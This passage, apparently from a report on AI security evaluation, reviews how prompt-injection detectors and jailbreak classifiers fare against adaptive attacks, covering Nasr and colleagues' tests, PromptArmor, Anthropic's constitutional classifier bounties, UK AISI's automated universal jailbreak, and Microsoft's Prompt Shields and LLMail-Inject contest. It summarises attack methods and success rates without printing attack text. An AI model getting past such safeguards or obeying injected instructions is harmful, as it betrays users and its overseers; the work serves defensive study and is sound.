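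| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

The attack success rates are for the detector and the agent together. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack when paired with Gemini. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep any of their modest protective effect if operators tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

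The GPT-5 Mini results show another weakness of static tests. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, even with no detector, so any detector in front of it would have appeared perfect. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, both with no detector and with PromptGuard. Its success rate against Protect AI's detector was higher, but the researchers left out some of the attacker's goals in that test, and a difference of a few points on about 80 scenarios means little.

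### Results for the other eight defences

The remaining defences change the agent's instructions, retrain the language model, or look for signs that outside text has taken control of it. The table covers the four the researchers tested with the search method. Its figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a language model.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive search |
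|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2%, as its developers reported | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks on the first two defences had success rates "as low as 1%". That figure comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which resisted most fixed attacks even without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the rate only from 30% to 28%.

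The researchers used reinforcement learning against the other four. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which retrain the model. Data Sentinel prompts a language model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The new attacks bypassed it in every case and made the protected model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

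The researchers caution that these figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. They generally followed each original paper's test, so the benchmark, the attacker's goal and the underlying model vary. A 98% success rate at eliciting harmful content and a 71% rate at making an agent send an email don't show that one defence is weaker than the other. The study does establish that a low success rate for fixed attacks was a poor guide to how each defence would perform against an attacker who adapted.

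### What makes an adaptive test fair

A success rate from an adaptive test means little without the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when attackers had 150 queries and 66% when they had the full budget. The success rate also depends on the attack program. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, an existing program succeeded in two, while the paper's new one succeeded in six with only 25 queries. The paper also reports that comparing results with earlier adaptive tests is difficult because few have reproducible code.

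Testers should also state what the attacker could see and know. Against MELON on the Llama-3.3-70B model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of how the defence worked and in 95% with it. In the detector tests, the attacker could see confidence scores, which a live service may withhold. Nasr and colleagues didn't report a run without those scores, so readers can't tell how much the scores helped.

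An altered text must still serve its purpose, which is easier to check for an injection than for a reworded film review that must keep its meaning. AgentDojo inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to see, for example, whether the agent sent the attacker's email. The contest interface also required the agent to finish the user's own task, since an unfinished task might alert the victim. In the published results, however, the researchers judged success only by the attacker's goal, to match the automated tests.

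Someone also has to review the successful attacks by hand. In the StruQ test, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a tendency of language models and revealed little about the defence. Programs that judge whether an answer is harmful are also classifiers, and an attack can fool them. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks manually, and human judges settled contestants' appeals.

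The success rate can depend heavily on whether it is counted per group, per person or per submission. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people had tried, and the best of those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. The rates per submission are far lower. Against MELON they ranged from 0.0% to 2.4%, depending on the model.

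### Whether the attacker is realistic

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. But their search attack stopped at 800 queries and rarely improved after 100 to 200. Against PromptGuard with Gemini, it succeeded in 94% of scenarios, and half of those successes took 21 queries or fewer, so a limit of 21 queries would still have let it beat about 47% of scenarios. The fact that real attackers have limited queries is a stronger objection to the reinforcement-learning results, which required training an attacking model.

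Live services can also suspend an account after several flagged attempts, which the experiments did not include. Suspension could matter a great deal for jailbreaks, where the attacker is normally the user, but it helps less against indirect injections, because someone who plants text in an email or a web page may have no account to suspend. That person also sees much less of the agent's response than the search program did. Anyone can download PromptGuard, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and practise attacks in private, although the agent that the detector protects may react differently from the attacker's own copy.

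A detector is usually one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a defence and accept that they can stop unsophisticated attacks. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of several guardrails, but give no separate figures for those combinations.

Other kinds of defensive layer may resist attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that check an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the language model. Several of these systems reportedly stop nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues did not test one of them, CaMeL, or similar designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. They said their attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and that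 such designs suit only some tasks. Five of the fourteen researchers had helped write the CaMeL paper. Their finding that all twelve defences failed therefore doesn't extend to these designs.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for a layer outside the model. It tested nine arrangements against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let none through in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract planted secrets, which are probably much easier for code to recognise than a harmful answer or an unwanted email.

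### PromptArmor and the choice of attacker

Some developers do run their own adaptive tests and report that their defence passed. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as a detector. The model checks each piece of outside text for injected instructions and quotes any it finds so that a program can delete them. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 54.53% to 0.00%.

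For the adaptive test, Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and refines those that succeed. They ran it once against agents with no defence and once against agents protected by PromptArmor. After each run they kept the five most successful templates and tried them on both kinds of agent.

| | Success with no defence | Success with PromptArmor | Attacks PromptArmor missed |
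|---|---|---|---|
| Templates developed without PromptArmor | 70.48% | 0.00% | 4.86% |
| Templates developed against PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% | 2.26% |

The other figures suggest that AgentVigil was a weak attacker, which makes the 0.34% less impressive. PromptArmor missed a smaller share of the attacks developed against it than of the others, so AgentVigil had apparently not learned to avoid detection. Its new templates were also much less effective against agents with no defence. This could mean that PromptArmor forces attackers to use weaker texts, or that AgentVigil's search went badly. A test with a stronger attacker could show which explanation is right.

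PromptArmor's developers tested it with AgentVigil, an attack program that five of them had helped to create. They don't report how many queries it made. Using their own tool was a natural choice, and there is no sign that they picked an easy attack on purpose, but developers have less reason than a rival to continue after an attack on their own defence fails. Nasr and colleagues cite PromptArmor as an example of a defence tested with an attack program that nobody had designed to break it. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, had met the same problem in 2020, when they and two other researchers beat thirteen defences for classifiers and found shortcomings in the developers' own adaptive tests (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*).

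Outsiders have since tested PromptArmor, with less favourable results. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences, including PromptArmor, PIGuard and PromptGuard, and found none that both resisted adaptive attacks and left the protected model useful, although the protected model was small in most of these tests. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly written attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases with PromptArmor and 17.5% without it. Those attacks weren't adaptive, and the set was probably small, since every published rate is a multiple of 2.5%. In the same experiment, no attack succeeded on a selection of older AgentDojo cases, with or without a defence.

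One remedy is for people other than the developer to write the attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a shared platform that keeps attacks, defences, test cases and scoring in separate modules, so a developer can submit a defence and test it against other people's attacks. On a smaller scale, Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers publish their code and make it easy for people to try to break the defence by hand.

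### Vassilev's argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

These results all concern particular defences, but Apostol Vassilev, lead author of the NIST taxonomy, argues that no defence can stop every attack. His proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), is based on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

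He starts from three premises. Everything an AI system does is computation, so a guardrail is a program that checks statements and accepts only those it can prove. The organisation's policy makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence.

The proof then considers, for an unacceptable prompt *x* and a number *n*, the statement

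T = "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, T must be true for some of them. Suppose the guardrail could prove T for one of these prompts. A program could then search all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt *x* for which it finds a proof of T. That program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ *n* more to store *n*. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and *n* is 1,000,000, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. A program with far fewer than 1,000,000 bits would therefore output *x*, which contradicts T. So for large *n*, T is true of some prompts, but the guardrail can never prove it for any of them.

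Vassilev's proof doesn't quite establish the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. T is about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, while a guardrail has to classify the prompt as acceptable or unacceptable. A filter might block a prompt without any information about the programs that could produce it. Vassilev also defines unacceptable prompts as those that the policy blocks. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is also finite, and nothing gets past it, so the conclusion makes sense only for systems that must still answer legitimate requests.

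*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) presents a related result about guardrails that decide whether to let an agent run a program. When a program counts as dangerous because of its behaviour, no such guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, so there is still a trade-off between detection and false positives.

Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev extends his theorem to this case and adds that there are far too many strings for any organisation to test. Because the number is finite, though, a complete list of unacceptable prompts could exist in principle, and the difficulty is the amount of work needed to compile it.

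Even if an evading prompt always exists, the proof doesn't show how hard it is to find. It could take ten attempts or more computing power than anyone will ever have. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding such prompts, which he thinks leaves defenders room to improve. In NIST's announcement of June 2026, he recommends constant red teaming, updates to block newly discovered attacks, and preparations to limit the damage when one succeeds. He wants finding a new attack to take more resources than attackers have.

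Testers can measure whether a defence forces an attacker to make more queries. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 21 with PromptGuard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the protection, especially PIGuard's. But where the search succeeded, even the best of the four detectors made the typical attack less than four times as long.

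## A vendor tests its own classifiers: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

PromptArmor's developers tested their detector with a single attack program. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, instead paid people to attack its detectors, which it calls constitutional classifiers. It has since more than doubled the top reward. The classifiers screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

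### Training from written rules

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), explains how the researchers turned the list into training data. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote questions for every category and then answered them. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless questions from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

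The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read Claude's answer as Claude produced it and estimated, after each token, the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If z_i is the classifier's raw score after token *i*, and σ converts a raw score to a number between 0 and 1, the score after *t* tokens is

p_t = max(σ(z_1), σ(z_2), …, σ(z_t)).

Suppose the first three tokens score 0.02, 0.70 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.60. The service stops the answer at the second token, so the lower third score makes no difference. Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted training towards using the highest score so far because this matches live use, where the service can't take back a decision to stop.

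### The first paid test

Anthropic ran its first test of a prototype through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red teamers and newcomers. About 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

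Participants knew how the system was built and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten of the forbidden questions they were given. To grade the answers, one language model listed the details that an unguarded model usually gave, and another counted how many of them the participant had obtained. An answer passed if it reached half the unguarded model's average score. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could then submit once more. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

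None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, but nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, so the researchers believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

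One other report seemed to contain answers to every question. Anthropic traced this to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers did not count it as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked. For a customer or an attacker, though, the result would have been the same as if the classifier had failed.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No vendor could sell such a system, so the test showed only that the method could resist attack when its developers ignored how often it refused legitimate users.

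### Why one answer and ten answers are different findings

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because they had in mind an attacker who wants to make a weapon but lacks expertise. Such a person needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell whether the help is correct. In the researchers' simplified model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the attacker can use it at every step.

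The model is less reassuring about an attacker who already knows nine of the ten steps and needs only one answer. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. In February 2025 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed with the target, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. The published results support his point, since at least nine reports would have met a target of more than half the questions.

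### A usable version and its automated test

Anthropic then retrained the classifiers from a smaller language model, expanded the list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. The company tested it with an automated set of jailbreaks, some of which used techniques missing from the training data. The success rate against Claude was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

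The 86% covers only jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training, because the researchers had discarded the rest. The rule for success had also changed. An answer now needed to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, but it also had to include at least two harmful topics and address the original question. More importantly, the test was static, and the developers had chosen the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset. The 4.4% may therefore understate how often even attacks of the same kind succeed.

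The same paper found that the classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Screening increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The classifiers refused chemistry questions more often than questions on other subjects, and the refusal rate also depended on how much the written rules covered. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules on all four kinds of weapon, the resulting classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.

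### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack this kind of system online. The demonstration had eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants when they had passed one. Anthropic reports that the 339 people who passed at least one question made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. Altogether, 13,960 people tried, for more than 10,000 hours in total.

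Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The other two had obtained detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 midway through the week, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

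This test produced one success or four, depending on the rule. The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. The company left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target, but in normal operation it could have investigated users who were blocked repeatedly and updated the classifiers. Participants also had a grader that told them when an answer was good enough, which real attackers would lack. But someone with a serious purpose might work for longer than a week.

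### Later bounties and a new design

In May, Anthropic (2025) opened its next programme, which offered invited participants up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ended on 18 May, and a new one began four days later for Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results from this period of testing and describes the design that followed.

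Further attacks had revealed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, because either can look harmless when read alone. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more expensive, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it and sent it only suspicious exchanges. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's activations, the same kind of classifier that Fomin trained. The probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model. For those exchanges the system combines the two raw scores:

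z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, which σ converts to a score of 0.44. A strongly negative value from the second classifier can thus outweigh a false alarm from the probe. In tests on stored jailbreaks, the combination also caught more attacks than either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

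Red teamers attacked four designs, each time trying to get answers to eight questions. They succeeded on a question if the answer had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on at least six questions. The maximum reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000 over the campaigns.

| Design | Queries by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live queries refused | Added computing cost, first design = 100 |
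|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the attacks on the first design got the model to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported working an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that got all eight answers. The only high-risk vulnerability they found in it took 30 hours to find.

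Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system was the most robust of the four. The results support this, but the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable per query as the first design, the red teamers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none in about 12% of such campaigns. If it had been as vulnerable as the two-stage system, a result this good would occur about half the time. The campaigns also differed because Anthropic changed four of the questions, adjusted the rewards to favour universal attacks and gave later participants practice questions, which should have helped them.

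Whether an attack counts as a universal jailbreak again depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries". The one serious attack on the final system worked on at least six of eight queries, which arguably made it universal by that description, but they count none because no attack worked on all eight. In another footnote, they disclose that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort, although the bounty participants had found none.

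Answers obtained by a jailbreak can also be worse than the model's normal ones. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### What the new design costs

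To measure refusals, Anthropic ran the final system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, presents this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the older figure came from a different model, traffic sample and set of rules. In the table above, the rate falls by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

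The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% in the first paper. A safeguard that needs less computation is more likely to stay switched on for every user, so this result matters as much in practice as the change in refusals.

### Tests by government institutes

Two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the classifiers with better access than bounty participants had. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave them: early prototypes, protected and unprotected versions of its models, documents about the design and known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and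 then adapt it to each layer of defence. The work was voluntary and included tests of the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

The institutes found several kinds of vulnerability, including universal jailbreaks, before and after release. Anthropic fixed some individually, but it redesigned the safeguards after one universal jailbreak because a narrow fix would have left similar attacks possible. The company gives no figures for the testers' hours or success rates, so nobody can compare this work directly with the bounties. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of UK AISI's red team also describes finding attacks on the classifiers and working with Anthropic to fix the vulnerabilities.

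UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports that an automated attack produced a universal jailbreak of the constitutional classifiers using only feedback on whether the system had blocked each input. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak would have met its bounty programme's standard and that it knew of no earlier successful, fully automated attack of this kind.

The attack used about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the whole bounty campaign against the final system, but cost only about $330 to run. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. UK AISI notes that it used accounts that were exempt from bans. The result shows that the classifiers can be broken, but not that an amateur with an ordinary account could do it. Anthropic developed countermeasures before publication.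 UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, since better classification of single exchanges may not be enough.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the difference between a universal and a narrow jailbreak became a matter of government policy. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model whose safeguards also limit help with cyberattacks. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

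The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls this a narrow jailbreak and argues that other public models could do the same. It says its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

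Anthropic's argument that other models had the same ability is stronger than its appeal to the universal standard. That standard suits a weapon that takes many steps to make, but a single working exploit can do harm by itself, so a test of cyber safeguards also needs to measure how serious the worst answer is.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then, the company had trained a new classifier to block the technique that an outside party had reported weeks earlier. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

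### What the vendor can see, and what it controls

Much of this testing would be impossible without the vendor. Only Anthropic can train a probe on Claude's activations or try a new classifier on live conversations. It can also supply an unguarded model, so testers can judge how much a jailbreak obtained, and repair a weakness as soon as someone reports it. An outsider with an ordinary account might spend weeks finding an attack and still not know whether it worked because of the classifier, Claude's own training or a software error like the one in the first bounty.

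But Anthropic also chooses the questions, invites the participants, runs the grader and decides what to publish. The current bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of biological questions, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model and its live classifiers. The company judges reports by its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without permission, they can't reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

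Some secrecy is reasonable when the answers concern biological weapons, but it prevents readers from checking how Anthropic graded a report or whether the company left out an awkward one. Anthropic has disclosed unfavourable results, including the successful attacks in the demonstration and its own grader's errors, which makes its account more credible. Still, bounty participants can't publicly dispute what counts as universal if doing so would reveal their results.

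Government institutes are better placed to challenge the vendor, but they need its consent to test a model before release. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI would not test the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. The institute can still find weaknesses later, but customers will already be using the model by then.

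## A classifier inside a managed service: Microsoft's prompt-injection detector

Microsoft supplies prompt-injection detectors in two forms. Developers who build software on Azure, its cloud platform, can send text to a detector called Prompt Shields. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, contains a related filter that customers cannot inspect or replace. The amount of testing customers can do depends on which form they use.

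### Prompt Shields and the Copilot filter

Microsoft (2025) describes Prompt Shields as a classifier that it trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. In its documentation, Microsoft separates user prompt attacks, which the user writes, from document attacks, which are indirect injections. The customer chooses whether to scan the user's input, the responses of software tools (for example, a program that fetches web pages for the model), or both. The customer also chooses whether to block flagged text or only annotate it, which lets the text through with a label.

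For each request, the service reports whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text out. Both answers are true or false, so anyone testing the detector through this service gets only its labels.

A customer's settings can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Suppose a company builds a help-desk assistant that uses a tool to fetch product manuals, but turns on scanning only for what users type. The detector never scans the manuals, so an injection hidden in one of them will reach the model whether the detection rate is 50% or 99%.

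According to its security documentation, Microsoft runs classifiers for "cross-prompt injection", its term for indirect injection, at several layers of Copilot. Copilot blocks a user's prompt if a classifier flags it, and ignores any flagged instructions in documents it has retrieved. Customers can't confirm that these classifiers are the same version as Prompt Shields, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

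Microsoft combines the classifiers with other defences. Copilot can read only what its user may read, the user must start or approve actions such as sending an email, and the company has removed some of the ways data could leave. Microsoft calls the classifiers a probabilistic defence because they lower the chance of a successful attack without ruling it out. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, but says nobody yet knows how to detect every indirect injection with certainty.

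Customers can see some of what the Copilot filter catches. Microsoft acknowledges in an announcement about Defender, its security software, that customers' security teams previously couldn't see attempted injections. Defender's logs now show when the filter has flagged a user's prompt or an injection in a file stored on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and they identify the file. A security team can use these logs to find an attacker who keeps trying, but not to calculate a detection rate, because an attack that the filter misses produces no flag.

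### How duties move from the platform to finished software

Microsoft publishes a shared-responsibility model for AI, which divides security tasks between vendor and customer. The model has three layers. The AI platform is the language model and the machines that run it. The AI application is the software that people use, along with its connections to documents and other programs. AI usage covers who may use the application, for what purposes, and with what training.

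The division of duties also depends on what the customer buys. With infrastructure, the customer rents computing power and supplies the rest. With a platform, the customer builds an application around a model that Microsoft runs. With finished software, such as Copilot, the customer buys the complete product. The table shows this division for safety systems, the category that includes detectors, using the lists of duties in Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*.

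| | Infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system around the model | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Safety system in the application | Customer | Customer | Microsoft |
| Access rights, usage policies and staff training | Customer | Customer | Customer |

On the platform, customers may therefore use Prompt Shields, which Microsoft supplies, but they are responsible for whether their application is safe with it. In Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for both the classifier and the safety of the application.

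Microsoft describes in some detail who builds and runs each safety system, but says much less about who must test it. If whoever runs a system must also test it, Microsoft has to test the Copilot filter, and a platform customer has to test its own application with Prompt Shields in place. But the customer can't examine the classifier's training data or weights, so it has to trust part of the system without inspecting it.

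Microsoft's training material makes the division less clear. *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists prompt injection as a risk customers need to address through input validation, access controls and monitoring, and makes no exception for those who buy finished software. A Copilot customer can restrict access and watch for alerts, but has few ways to validate the text Copilot reads. Microsoft's contract terms also forbid customers to intentionally bypass the product's safety filters.

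Microsoft also recommends that organisations start with finished software, because it leaves them with the least to design and secure. This is sensible advice for a company with no security specialists, but it steers customers towards the product whose detector they are least able to test.

The scheme is one vendor's account of its own duties. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has proposed a more general framework for dividing such work.

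### Who tests the Copilot filter

Microsoft's own red team attacks Copilot. The company also hired Casaba Security, an outside firm, to test nine versions of Copilot across its office products. Casaba looked for ordinary software flaws and for the risks on a widely used list of weaknesses in language-model applications, which ranks prompt injection first. Microsoft says it promptly resolved what Casaba found, and customers can download the assessment. The public summary doesn't show how well the filter performs, because it gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

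Other outsiders can report flaws through Microsoft's bug bounty. Researchers from the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University tested six detectors, including Microsoft's. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports that they evaded the detectors at widely varying rates. They disclosed their findings to the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025.

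Because Microsoft runs the service, it can also study attacks in live use. Microsoft says its security researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants favour those companies in later answers. The companies hid these prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. A single customer would probably have seen only a few of the buttons and might have taken them for ordinary links.

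### LLMail-Inject: a public contest against the detectors

The fullest public test of Microsoft's classifier is the contest that supplied the LLMail attacks in Fomin's benchmark. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. All six core organisers worked at Microsoft for at least part of the project, and the paper's other authors include prize-winning contestants.

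The organisers built a simulated email assistant that could read and send messages. A contestant wrote one email, and the organisers placed it among harmless ones. A simulated user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages. The attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the contestant's email, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant sent an unauthorised message with the right recipient and content. In the most complex of the four scenarios, the assistant also had to find a profit forecast in another email and include it in the message.

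After each submission, contestants learned which of these steps had succeeded, and they could try again without penalty. A real attacker would get less feedback from a stranger's inbox, but could practise on their own account. Contestants knew how the defences worked, but couldn't see the assistant's replies, its instructions or the exact name of its email tool.

There were five defences:

- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's production classifier, which Abdelnabi and colleagues also call the text-based classifier.
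- TaskTracker, a linear probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text, to see whether the text has changed its task.
- A language-model judge, like the one Fomin tested.
- Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request.
- All four together.

The organisers tuned the detectors to keep their false-positive rates below 5% on test data that included 300 synthetic emails. The first phase had 40 challenges, one for each combination of four scenarios, five defences and two language models. It ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and drew 621 participants in 292 teams, who made 370,724 submissions.

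The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase from 13 March to 17 April 2025. They updated Prompt Shield, rewrote the judge's instructions, moved TaskTracker to newer models, and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Another 218 people joined, and this phase received 90,916 submissions. Across both phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different texts.

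### Which defences held

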